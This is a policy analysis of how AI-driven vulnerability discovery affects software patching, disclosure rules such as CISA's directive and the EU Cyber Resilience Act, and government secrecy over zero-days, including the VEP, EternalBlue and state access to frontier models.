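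A product can hold an official security certificate and still have known flaws. Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating products, allows a flaw to remain if exploiting it would take more time and skill than the certified level assumes an attacker has. AI reduces the time and skill needed. But evaluators reconsider a certificate when the product changes or the certificate expires, not when attacks become easier, so a product could keep its certificate after attackers at the assumed level had become able to exploit its flaws.

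### Whether cheaper repair and faster updates close the gap

If AI makes flaws as easy to repair as to find, known flaws need not pile up. Sistany notes that automated systems already produce plausible patches for more than 80% of the flaws in some benchmarks. But those flaws come with a working demonstration and existing tests, which makes them easier than average to repair. PatchBench also found that many plausible patches leave the underlying mistake in place.

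Sistany makes the stronger claim that better patches can't solve the problem while most of the effort goes into other steps. The software maker has to find out what else a change might break, adapt it to older versions and fit it into a release schedule, and customers then have to upgrade. Sistany acknowledges that this is an argument rather than a measurement, and that it would fail if writing patches turned out to take most of the effort. Firefox's gain in efficiency is some evidence against it, but Mozilla controls a single main product and can send updates directly to users, so the later stages take unusually little effort.

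Automatic updates address the part of the problem that Verizon measured. They also keep the work of installing patches from growing in proportion to the number of flaws. Firefox 150, for example, fixed hundreds of flaws, but each user needed to install only one update.

Faster releases help in a similar way. In an open-source program, a repair may be visible in the public code before users receive it, so a shorter release cycle gives attackers less time to study the repair while users are still unprotected. But a company that tests every version of Firefox before installing it now has to do so every two weeks. If it can't, it will skip versions or install them late. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* advises companies to prepare for an influx of patches as AI finds more flaws.

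Some organisations have good reasons to wait, because a faulty update might stop a factory's production line or make a hospital system unavailable. A week of testing adds little risk if attackers need a month to build an exploit, but it can leave systems open to attack if they need only a day or two. As exploits arrive faster, more organisations may do better to install updates first and reverse them if something breaks. This requires reliable backups and someone available to deal with failures, which smaller organisations often lack.

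Easier repair and automatic updates should work well for browsers, phones and online services, because their makers can deliver fixes themselves. They help much less where the person running the software has to locate it, then test and install the update.

### Organisations and devices left behind

The companies that Murphy and Stone described, with old software and few security staff, used to benefit from being unattractive targets. Automated attacks weaken that protection because trying one more website takes almost no extra effort. The attack on French media and education sites fits this pattern, though one case isn't enough to tell how far criminals have changed their choice of targets.

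Smaller organisations also depend more on public information about which flaws are urgent. Much of this comes from the National Vulnerability Database, in which US government analysts add severity ratings and other details to CVE entries. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that the analysts processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, about 45% more than in any previous year, but still fell further behind. They now prioritise certain entries, including those for critical software, and have no immediate plans to process the rest. Without a rating, a small organisation may not know whether a flaw matters, whereas a large company can pay its own experts to assess it.

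An organisation's security also depends on how quickly its suppliers patch. A bank that updates everything within a day may still lose data because a contractor took two months. Suppliers and other outside organisations played a part in 48% of the breaches Verizon studied, a share that had risen by 60% in a year.

The hardest cases are systems that nobody can update, because the maker has closed, ended support or never provided a way to install patches. Each flaw that researchers discover in such a system adds to what attackers know, and none is ever repaired. Abbasi reports that about 9% of the KEV items in Qualys's records, roughly 47 million, have no near-term prospect of repair. Some of these are probably on neglected machines whose owners could install an update.

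Sistany thinks that old systems make up most of the security problem, and disagrees with people who treat them as a temporary problem on the way to secure software. Makers can scan new code before release or prove that it meets a specification, but neither method repairs equipment already in use. Attackers can adopt AI within months, while replacing old equipment may take a decade.

Owners can still replace an old device, disconnect it from the internet or restrict who can reach it. Sistany doesn't count disconnecting a device or restricting access as repairs, because the flaw remains. But if a device can't accept updates, these two measures may prevent more attacks than any amount of further scanning.

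### Deadlines and reporting duties

On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them postpone lower-risk ones. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA presented the directive partly as a response to AI, which had increased the number of known flaws and shortened the time available to fix them. An earlier directive set deadlines for KEV flaws but did not penalise agencies that missed them, according to SecurityWeek.

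Agencies now have to consider four things about each flaw: whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker could automate every step of exploiting it, and how much control it would give the attacker. As Sistany explains, agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four conditions. They have more time for less serious combinations. Flaws in the lowest category can wait until the agency next upgrades or rebuilds the system, even if nobody has set a date for that.

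Three days is much faster than the median of 43. It would have been just soon enough for the PaperCut campaign, which began four days after disclosure, but too slow for an attacker who developed an exploit within one day, as quickly as the researchers did.

Agencies can reasonably postpone fixing most flaws if they can tell which ones matter. According to VulnCheck figures cited by Pesoli and colleagues, of the flaws published in 2025, attackers are known to have exploited only about 1% by the end of that year. An agency that treated every flaw as an emergency would waste most of its effort and might take longer to fix the dangerous ones.

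Sistany worries that three of the four conditions are really estimates of how likely someone else is to find and use the flaw. CISA chose them based on experience from a time when attacks took scarce expertise. If AI makes more flaws easy to exploit automatically, agencies will have to move more of them into the urgent categories, and their workload will grow again. A serious design flaw in a system that isn't connected to the internet could also stay at the bottom of the list for years, and an attacker who gets into the network by another route could then use it.

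Sistany considers one feature of the directive a model for other rules. The deadline starts when CISA lists a flaw as exploited or when the agency's own monitoring records it, whichever comes first. Agencies already have to send CISA this monitoring data, so CISA would notice if they tried to avoid deadlines by looking for fewer flaws. Without that oversight, an organisation required to fix every flaw it found could most easily comply by not looking.

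The directive applies only to federal civilian agencies, but it may influence companies that work with them. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) notes that the directive does not bind contractors, but that agencies must review their contracts with those that run or support government systems. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, has made matching rules compulsory from 7 December. Local governments, small businesses and home users have no such deadline, although CISA encourages everyone to adopt similar practices.

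The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act places duties on product makers instead of the organisations that use their products. Sistany reports that since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The requirement also covers products already on the market by that date.

Under the Act, a maker that finds a flaw itself and decides not to fix it does not have to report it until someone exploits it. A compliance specialist told Sistany that makers would have a reason to fix such flaws early, to avoid sending an urgent notice later. Sistany accepts this but expects it to change the order in which makers fix flaws more than the number they fix, because they still have the same engineers and release dates. Makers may also favour the flaws that outsiders are most likely to find,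 which are not always the most harmful.

The Act's requirements to handle and repair flaws don't apply until 11 December 2027, which falls in the last month of the two-year transition that Chauvin forecast.

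## What the public record shows about governments that keep flaws secret

CISA's deadlines apply to flaws that are already public. When a government finds a flaw nobody else has reported, it can tell the software's maker, who can then release a patch to protect everyone who installs it. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it for spying or attack, which leaves its own citizens exposed to anyone else who finds it.

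Spy agencies did not always have to choose between exploiting a flaw and getting it fixed. OODA Loop's *Vulnerabilities the search for buried treasure and the US government* notes that the Soviet Union used its own communications technology, so American agencies could exploit a weakness in it without leaving Americans at risk. Rival states now run much the same software, including Windows and Linux.

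The main argument for secrecy is that some targets are hard to watch in any other way. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, who wanted to keep some flaws secret to use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked".

### How the United States decides

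In the early 2000s, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's main electronic spying agency, decided alone which flaws to report. In 2010 the government created the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which several agencies review each flaw together. "Equities" means the competing interests of agencies that attack computers and agencies that protect them.

The process stayed secret until 2014, when Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American spy agencies, denied this and revealed the VEP to support its denial. The ODNI did not mention that most agencies had ignored the process until 2013. Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* cites Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser,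 as saying that only the NSA was reviewing flaws in those years, and not in the way the rules required.

A revised charter, published in November 2017, put the National Security Council in charge. The review board includes the Defense Department (with the NSA and Cyber Command), the CIA, ODNI, the White House budget office and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Energy and Commerce. Software makers and the public have no seat on the board. The NSA also runs the secretariat.

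An agency that finds a zero-day describes it to the secretariat and recommends whether to report it. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day, and they have five more to respond. If they disagree, they have seven business days to reach a compromise before the board decides, by a vote if necessary. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency should report the flaw within seven business days. If it chooses secrecy, the board reconsiders the flaw every year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or a rival state are using it.

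The board considers how widely people use the software, how much harm an attack could do, and how likely others are to find the flaw. It weighs these risks against the flaw's value for intelligence or law enforcement, and considers relations with companies and foreign partners. The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zetter that there is no reliable formula for judging these risks. Even Microsoft struggles to find out which medical devices or bank machines contain a given piece of its code.

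Agencies can keep a flaw from the board if they bought it under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under a similar arrangement, though they have to tell the board's chair. Sellers want non-disclosure agreements when they plan to sell the same flaw to other customers, so the exemption covers some of the flaws that other buyers are most likely to have too.

Britain has a similar system. GCHQ, its electronic spying agency, published details of its equities process in 2018, and an independent commissioner has overseen it since 2022.

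### What the disclosure figures reveal

ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* fills less than a page. In the year to September 2023, the government disclosed 39 flaws through the VEP. Agencies had submitted 29 for the first time that year, and the board had previously decided to keep the other ten secret. ODNI could not report how many of the 39 the makers had patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

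The appendix omits the number of flaws the government kept. Officials had previously said that they disclosed more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed. If that was true of the new submissions in 2023, the government kept at most three of them. At three a year, the ten older flaws would have taken more than three years to accumulate, so the board may have kept more in earlier years or released an unusually large part of its stock in 2023.

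Outside estimates of the total are also fairly low. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, argued in a talk that the NSA's stockpile probably held dozens of flaws, though most of his audience had guessed hundreds (Fortune, 2016). In a 2016 interview quoted in IBTimes UK's *NSA will continue to disclose zero-day bugs under Trump... for now*, Daniel also denied that the government held huge numbers. Both statements predate AI scanning, and neither man published a list that others could check.

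Critics object to the secrecy as much as to the decisions. Dave Aitel, a former NSA scientist, and Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, called the process broken. Kenway and Garcia argued in *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2021) that it lacked accountability, transparency and public trust. The public doesn't know how often agencies that attack computers outvote those that defend them. The law requires public figures going back to 2018, but when Zetter wrote, only those for 2023 had appeared. Congress's intelligence committees receive a classified report with more figures, but an aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zetter that even this does not allow proper oversight.

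Government disclosures make up a tiny share of all reported flaws. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November. In April, Mozilla alone fixed about 14 Firefox flaws a day, so roughly every three days it fixed as many as the government disclosed in a year. The government's disclosures matter only if they include unusually dangerous flaws that others would have missed.

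### "Nobody but us"

The NSA uses the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for flaws that it believes only the United States can exploit. Keeping such a flaw secret would put Americans at little risk, because no rival could use it against them. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of a weakness in encryption that takes "four acres of Cray computers in the basement" to exploit. He thought the agency had no legal or ethical duty to help fix it.

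In Hayden's example, rivals might know about the weakness but lack the computing power to use it. A flaw can also count as NOBUS because rivals lack the skill or money to find it or to build an exploit. The case for keeping this second kind of flaw secret depends on others rarely finding the same flaws.

Even low overlap adds up when there are many rivals. If each of ten rivals has an independent 5% chance of finding a flaw, there is a 40% chance that at least one will find it. If better tools raise each rival's chance to 10%, the chance that at least one finds it rises to 65%. RAND's yearly rate of about 6% may understate the overlap because it misses flaws that another spy agency found and kept secret.

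AI weakens NOBUS claims that rest on skill. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, from the security news outlet Risky Business, argues that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model as strong as Mythos 5 on their own computer. AISI estimates that the best open models trail the closed ones by four to seven months, so anyone with an open model might be able to find by August a flaw that only the newest model could find in January. Claims that rest on computing power may last longer, because a rival who downloads a model still needs the machines to run it millions of times.

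The NSA's judgement about its own tools has also proved unreliable. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish tools stolen from the agency. According to Healey's *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, some of them worked against Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet products that protected American companies and critical infrastructure. People with little skill could use some of the leaked tools, so only secrecy had stopped others from exploiting the same flaws.

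### EternalBlue

The most damaging tool in the leak was EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years. The agency warned Microsoft only after learning that somebody had stolen it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers publish their first NSA tools |
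| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch for the flaw |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 12 May 2017 | The WannaCry attack begins |
| 27 June 2017 | The NotPetya attack begins |

WannaCry locked the files on infected computers and demanded payment. It spread between machines without anyone clicking on anything, and within days had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. Estimates of the total cost run as high as $4 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

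NotPetya began in Ukraine, in a tampered update to accounting software, and spread to multinational companies including the shipping firm Maersk, permanently destroying data. A White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion, and the United States and its allies blamed Russian military intelligence. EternalBlue accounts for only part of that damage, because NotPetya also used stolen passwords to reach patched computers.

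Microsoft had released the patch 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya, so people who defend the NSA can blame slow updates. But if the agency had reported the flaw five years earlier, far fewer computers would still have lacked the patch in 2017. Attackers would also have had to write their own exploit, whereas the leak gave them a reliable one that experts had used for years.

A thief can take a government's whole collection of flaws at once, including flaws that no rival would ever have found, whereas independent rediscovery exposes them one at a time, and NOBUS flaws should be among the last to go. Hayden, who had defended the NSA after earlier leaks, said afterwards that he could not defend an agency that kept powerful tools but failed to protect them.

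EternalBlue is strong evidence of how much harm a leaked exploit can do, but it is a poor guide to how often secret flaws cause harm, since the public learned about it through the leak. If an agency used another flaw for years to watch a hostile military and nobody else ever found it, the public would probably never hear of it.

### China's reporting rule

The American process covers flaws that the government finds or receives, while China requires companies to report theirs to the government. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing's effects, summarises the Chinese rule.

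Since 1 September 2021, China has required makers to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers may not publish details of a flaw before a fix exists, or share them with any foreign organisation except the product's maker.

The ministry can therefore learn about a flaw long before users can protect themselves. If a maker takes 90 days to prepare a patch, the ministry knows about the flaw for at least 88 of those days. The European Union's reporting duty is narrower, because it covers only flaws that attackers are already using.

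Some evidence suggests that Chinese spies benefit from the rule. In its 2022 Digital Defense Report, Microsoft said that Chinese state groups had used more zero-days over the previous year and that the rule was a likely reason. In 2023, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced how the ministry shares reports with other bodies, including some with ties to China's main civilian spy agency. Neither study followed a flaw from a company's compulsory report to an attack. Chinese groups may also have used more zero-days because they had more staff or bought more flaws. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) dates China's efforts to reshape the zero-day market to 2016, five years before the rule.

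The rule has not kept Chinese companies' flaws out of the public record. Of the 2,099 that became public between October 2025 and September 2026, 94% have a CVE number, and the other 122 appear only in China's national database. But these figures leave out unpublished flaws and don't show what the ministry did with the published ones beforehand.

AI scanning could make the rule more valuable to the Chinese state. If Chinese companies scan their products as thoroughly as Mozilla scans Firefox, the ministry will receive many more reports without searching for flaws itself. Most would concern flaws in Chinese products, and those flaws are more useful for watching people in China and customers abroad than for breaking into American software.

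### What governments have done about AI scanning

Uren argued in *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model* (April 2026) that the NSA and Cyber Command needed access to models from every American AI company, because nobody could predict which would be best at finding flaws. Two months later, President Trump signed an executive order that could give the government such access before most defenders get it.

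The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) instructs agencies to set up a secret test of models' cyber skills. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this arrangement to create a compulsory licence for new models.

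*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure project disclose.io, objects that the 30 days give advance notice to the government and not to defenders. An agency could use that time to protect its own systems, but also to search other people's software for flaws before the makers have access to the model. The order leaves the terms of use to later agreements with developers and does not mention the VEP.

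The order also created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department) manage it together, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The clearinghouse checks reports, removes duplicates and passes flaws to software makers through an existing disclosure system. Participation is voluntary. In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts said the government had promised too much, though they thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

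Gold Eagle is the clearest example of a government changing how it handles disclosure because of AI, and it favours repair. But the NSA belongs to one of the departments that manage it, so people who look for ways to attack may see some reports before the software's makers have patched the flaws. China's rule raises the same concern, although American companies can choose not to take part in Gold Eagle.

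In August, the White House allowed private companies to carry out offensive cyber operations, according to Risky Business' *White House lets private companies carry out offensive cyber ops* (2026). This may increase demand for secret flaws. The VEP covers flaws that government contractors find, but it's unclear whether that includes companies operating under the new policy. The same bulletin reports that suspected Chinese hackers used publicly available AI tools to break into Taiwanese government networks. The hackers have suspected state links, but the report doesn't show that they use these tools to stockpile zero-days.

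Disclosure deadlines in the private sector are also getting shorter. Project Zero, Google's team that looks for zero-day flaws, will give makers 60 days from February 2027 and 30 days from January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026). A spy agency that knows of a flaw Project Zero has also found will then have less time to use it before the maker publishes a patch.

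The VEP has not visibly adapted. In September, *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argued that the government must change how it keeps flaws for offensive use because AI will soon discover many more of them.

### Whether AI makes secrecy less worthwhile

The case for disclosure is that AI shortens the useful life of a secret flaw. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes an analysis by the cryptographer Matthew Green, who points out that police and spy agencies depend on a supply of undiscovered flaws to get into encrypted phones. If technology companies keep scanning and repairing their products, that supply could shrink. An agency that keeps a flaw secret to use next year may then find that the maker has fixed it.

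Suppose an agency keeps a flaw secret and gains intelligence worth $1 million a month until someone else finds it. There is a one-in-five chance that the finder is a criminal who does $20 million of damage, so the expected damage is $4 million. If nobody else finds the flaw for seven years, the agency gains $84 million, far more than the expected damage. If someone finds it after three months, the agency gains only $3 million, and the country would have been better off if the agency had reported the flaw.

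In this example, the argument fails if defenders scan so thoroughly that criminals find the flaw first only one time in ten. The expected damage then falls to $2 million, and keeping the flaw is worthwhile again. A shorter life for the flaw therefore favours disclosure most strongly when attackers are at least as likely as before to be the next to find it. That is a greater danger in neglected software than in a browser that its maker scans constantly.

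Governments could respond by using more flaws, sooner. The number of flaws an agency has ready is roughly the number it finds each year multiplied by the average number of years each one lasts. To keep 60 ready, an agency must find ten a year if each lasts six years, but 240 a year if each lasts three months. AI could make it affordable to find that many. An agency that expects to lose a flaw soon also has less reason to save it for an important target, and may use it against many people at once.

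The spyware industry provides some evidence for this view. The Atlantic Council notes that spyware vendors, which sell hacking tools to governments, topped Google's list of groups exploiting zero-days in 2025, ahead of state hackers. It expects AI to help vendors replenish their zero-days much more cheaply and quickly. Green expects the supply to shrink, but both could be right at different times. In *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"* (Schneier, 2026), Schneier predicts that the number of flaws people find will keep rising as AI improves and then fall as the models run out of flaws to find, though he doesn't know when the fall will begin. Until then, a government could replace lost flaws quickly, but afterwards it would have to search harder for each one.

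The VEP would work poorly under a policy of using more flaws for a shorter time. Notification, responses and discussion can take 13 business days before the board votes, which is a large part of the life of a flaw that lasts three months. The yearly review would come too late for such a flaw. If the NSA submitted 1,000 flaws a year, a board that meets monthly would have to consider more than 80 at each meeting. It would probably have to adopt general rules, which could favour either disclosure or secrecy. Healey told Zetter that he could easily imagine the Trump administration making secrecy the default.

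Commentary in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) calls for governments, software makers and infrastructure operators to coordinate disclosure nationally and internationally. A state has less reason to join if it believes its rivals will keep the flaws they find secret, although patching a flaw also stops any rival that has found it from using it.

How much a state gives up by disclosing flaws depends on how often its rivals hold the same ones, and only governments have good data on that. The ten older flaws that the United States released in 2023 could offer a little evidence, but the government has not published its reason for releasing them. Overlap between states may be higher than the RAND study suggests if the board released the flaws because rivals had started using them, but the release would be weak evidence about overlap if agencies had stopped needing them.

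## What a government's computing advantage would be worth once most software flaws are found

Suppose cheap scans have removed nearly every flaw AI models can find in widely used software, and one government can use ten times as much computation for the search as anyone else. That government could look for the last few flaws and keep them for spying or attack. Nobody has observed this situation, so any estimate of the advantage's value rests on premises, some better supported than others. In the table, "measured" means that somebody has collected data, "argued" means that published reasoning supports the premise, and "assumed" means that the public evidence doesn't settle it.

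| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| Companies own most of the world's AI computing power | Measured |
| A government could still outspend everyone else on the search for flaws | Assumed |
| Each further flaw takes more computation to find | Measured for fuzzers, argued for language models |
| Defenders can remove nearly all the flaws in widely used software | Argued |
| The leader loses its edge when there is little left to find | Argued |
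| Attackers have other ways in | Measured |

### Who owns the computing power

Governments and universities owned about 60% of the world's AI supercomputing power in 2019 and about 15% in 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Companies' share rose from less than 40% to about 80%. Epoch AI, which published the survey, also reports that the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year and the leading public ones 1.9-fold. At those rates, the ratio between them doubles about every two years.

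Ownership of AI computing power is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the total that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

The largest planned American public machine is small compared with OpenAI's computing capacity. The US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes Solstice, which will have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Equinox, with 10,000. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, an earlier Nvidia chip. If one Blackwell does the work of two and a half H100s, Solstice will have about 15% of OpenAI's capacity, and scientists will be using it for other work.

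Public data would not include a secret machine at a spy agency. But the survey probably misses more company machines than public-sector ones, because companies publish less about theirs. A machine on OpenAI's scale would also be hard to hide, since it would need enormous amounts of electricity, and chips from a handful of suppliers.

A government can rent computers instead of owning them, though. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* reports that Oracle will supply the Energy Department with AI computing while the new machines are built.

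A government might also outspend others on finding flaws without having the most computing power overall, because AI companies use most of their chips to train models and serve customers. At an assumed $2 per hour for the equivalent of one H100, a year of Solstice's full capacity would be worth about $4.4 billion. OpenAI's subsidised access for defenders is worth $1 billion over six months. A government that devoted a machine like Solstice to finding flaws could easily spend more than ten times as much as any one software maker, but probably not ten times as much as all defenders together.

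Other countries are also investing. About 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States support in their own national interest. Epoch AI says, however, that companies seem to own most of these projects. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, by the American think tank CNAS, counted more new infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. But the United States hosts about 75% of AI supercomputers, so the scenario fits the American government best.

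### What a government can get from AI companies

Most of the best models belong to companies, so a government that wants to use them has to agree terms with the companies or find a way to compel them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much each approach can achieve.

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The contract barred it from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept a similar term, and the company refused.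 On 3 March he declared the use of Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set the designation aside. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that the military can't plan around a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of an essential tool. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law.

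Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Krumins, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

Even if the government wins, the designation only lets it exclude Anthropic. It doesn't let the Pentagon use Claude without the restrictions, which is what Hegseth asked for. The Defense Production Act of 1950 might do more. It lets the president put defence orders ahead of other orders, but neither lawsuit tested whether it could make a company run a model for purposes the company forbids.

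Meanwhile, another part of the same department was apparently using Anthropic's strongest model. In April, a source told Axios (*NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026) that the NSA was among the roughly 40 organisations with access to Mythos Preview. In June, Ferreira (*NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, 2026) relayed a report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. The agency has not confirmed this. If it is true, the NSA got through a voluntary arrangement what the Pentagon had failed to get through threats.

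Government pressure on an AI company can also reduce the government's own access to the company's models. In June the administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching both off for every customer, according to the Associated Press (*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). Parts of the NSA then lost access to Mythos 5 too (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026).

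A government with access to a model may also lack enough computers to run it on a huge scale. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that the White House opposed giving Mythos to about 70 more companies. Officials cited security, but they also believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. If capacity is that tight, a very large government search might displace other customers, including defenders.

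By August the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026), but the government's testing programme was still voluntary. The public record therefore supports the view that the American government can use the best models, but it contains no evidence that the government has ever used ten times as much computation as anyone else to find flaws.

### Why a lead shrinks near a ceiling

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain that the biggest spenders usually reach a new capability first, and that others follow because better chips and methods keep making it cheaper to train a model to a given standard. Training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

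This has two effects. More people can afford performance that was previously the best available (the access effect), and anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model than before (the performance effect). In the paper's example, a large investor is the first to reach a given capability. A medium-sized company reaches it later, and eventually an individual does, but by then the large investor has something better.

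A government's lead shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a richer developer can no longer gain much by building a better one, and everyone else catches up.

In their analysis of the cost of training models, Pilz and colleagues initially assumed that spending stays constant and that everyone benefits equally from new methods. In practice, leaders have raised their spending faster than others and kept some methods secret, which widens the gap between them and everyone else, while published or stolen models narrow it. Whether the gap widens or narrows, a search can find no more flaws than the software contains.

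Suppose a program has 100 flaws, all equally hard to find. Its makers search first and fix the flaws they find. A state then searches independently, with either the same effort as the makers or ten times as much, which is like running ten searches of that size.

| Share the makers have repaired | Flaws the state finds with equal effort | Flaws it finds with ten times the effort | Gain from the extra computation |
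|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 59 | 50 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 99% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

With the extra computation, the government finds fifty more flaws that nobody else has reported when software makers have repaired only a tenth of the flaws. When they have repaired 99%, the extra computation adds almost nothing, because even an ordinary search would probably find the one flaw that remains.

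The result changes if some flaws are much harder to find than others. In the earlier example, where each group of ten flaws takes ten times as much searching as the one before, a state that matches the makers' effort ends up with about three secret flaws. A state that makes ten times the makers' effort ends up with about ten, and this holds however much both sides spend, until no harder group is left. The makers may stop because the next group costs too much, while the state can keep searching.

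A computing advantage therefore keeps its value until the flaws run out, even if defenders run out of money first. The exponential cost of longer searches and the repeated finds in Firefox suggest that mature programs contain flaws that are hard to find. Chauvin's observation that severe flaws are often easy to spot once somebody looks in the right place suggests that many of the remaining ones were overlooked. Probably some of the remaining flaws are hard to find and others were overlooked, but nobody has measured the proportions.

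### Where a lead could still pay

Pilz and colleagues allow an exception for contests in which one side gains only by beating the other. A stock trader who is slightly faster than everyone else can take most of the profit. Breaking into a computer is similar, because a spy who knows of one flaw that the defender missed may need no others. The NSA used the single Windows flaw behind EternalBlue for more than five years.

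This is a good reason to keep searching, but a weaker reason to search with ten times the computation. If the makers have repaired 99 of every 100 equally hard flaws, a state that makes an equal effort has a 63% chance of holding at least one they missed, and ten times the effort leaves that chance at 63%. A rival with ordinary resources would be just as likely to find the same last flaw, so keeping it secret is also risky. The exception matters much more if the last flaws are hard, since only the state would then have enough computation to find them.

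Extra computation may also help a state after the flaws have been found, because the state could use it to test combinations of them. Software makers often leave minor flaws unrepaired, and AI models can combine several into one serious attack. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of flaws. Ten minor flaws make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, although most combinations would not produce a working attack.

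A better opportunity is code that defenders have not scanned. Much of the software that interests spies, such as a rival's military systems or power station controls, is private, so public scanning campaigns don't cover it. There is some evidence that such systems are weak. In June a US official confirmed to the Associated Press that an Anthropic model had found vulnerabilities in classified American systems. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, had said that the model broke into almost all of them within hours.

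*Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a red-team exercise, in which friendly testers play the attacker. Nobody has said how much access the testers started with, or how many of the weaknesses were in code rather than in settings. But if a model can find flaws in systems that the American government guards closely, other governments' systems are probably no more secure. A foreign state would first have to obtain a copy of the software or reach it over a network, and extra computation doesn't guarantee either. It would also have to act before the owner ran its own scan, and the spread of open models and sovereign AI projects makes such a scan more likely.

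A state could also exploit a short lead by acting quickly. Suppose it gets a new model three months before defenders do, software makers then take two months to find and repair the same flaws, and users take another 43 days to install the patches. The state would have more than six months to use the flaws it had found. Patching a flaw doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it to get in, so a state that repeated this with each new model could keep its access to some networks without holding a large stock of secret flaws.

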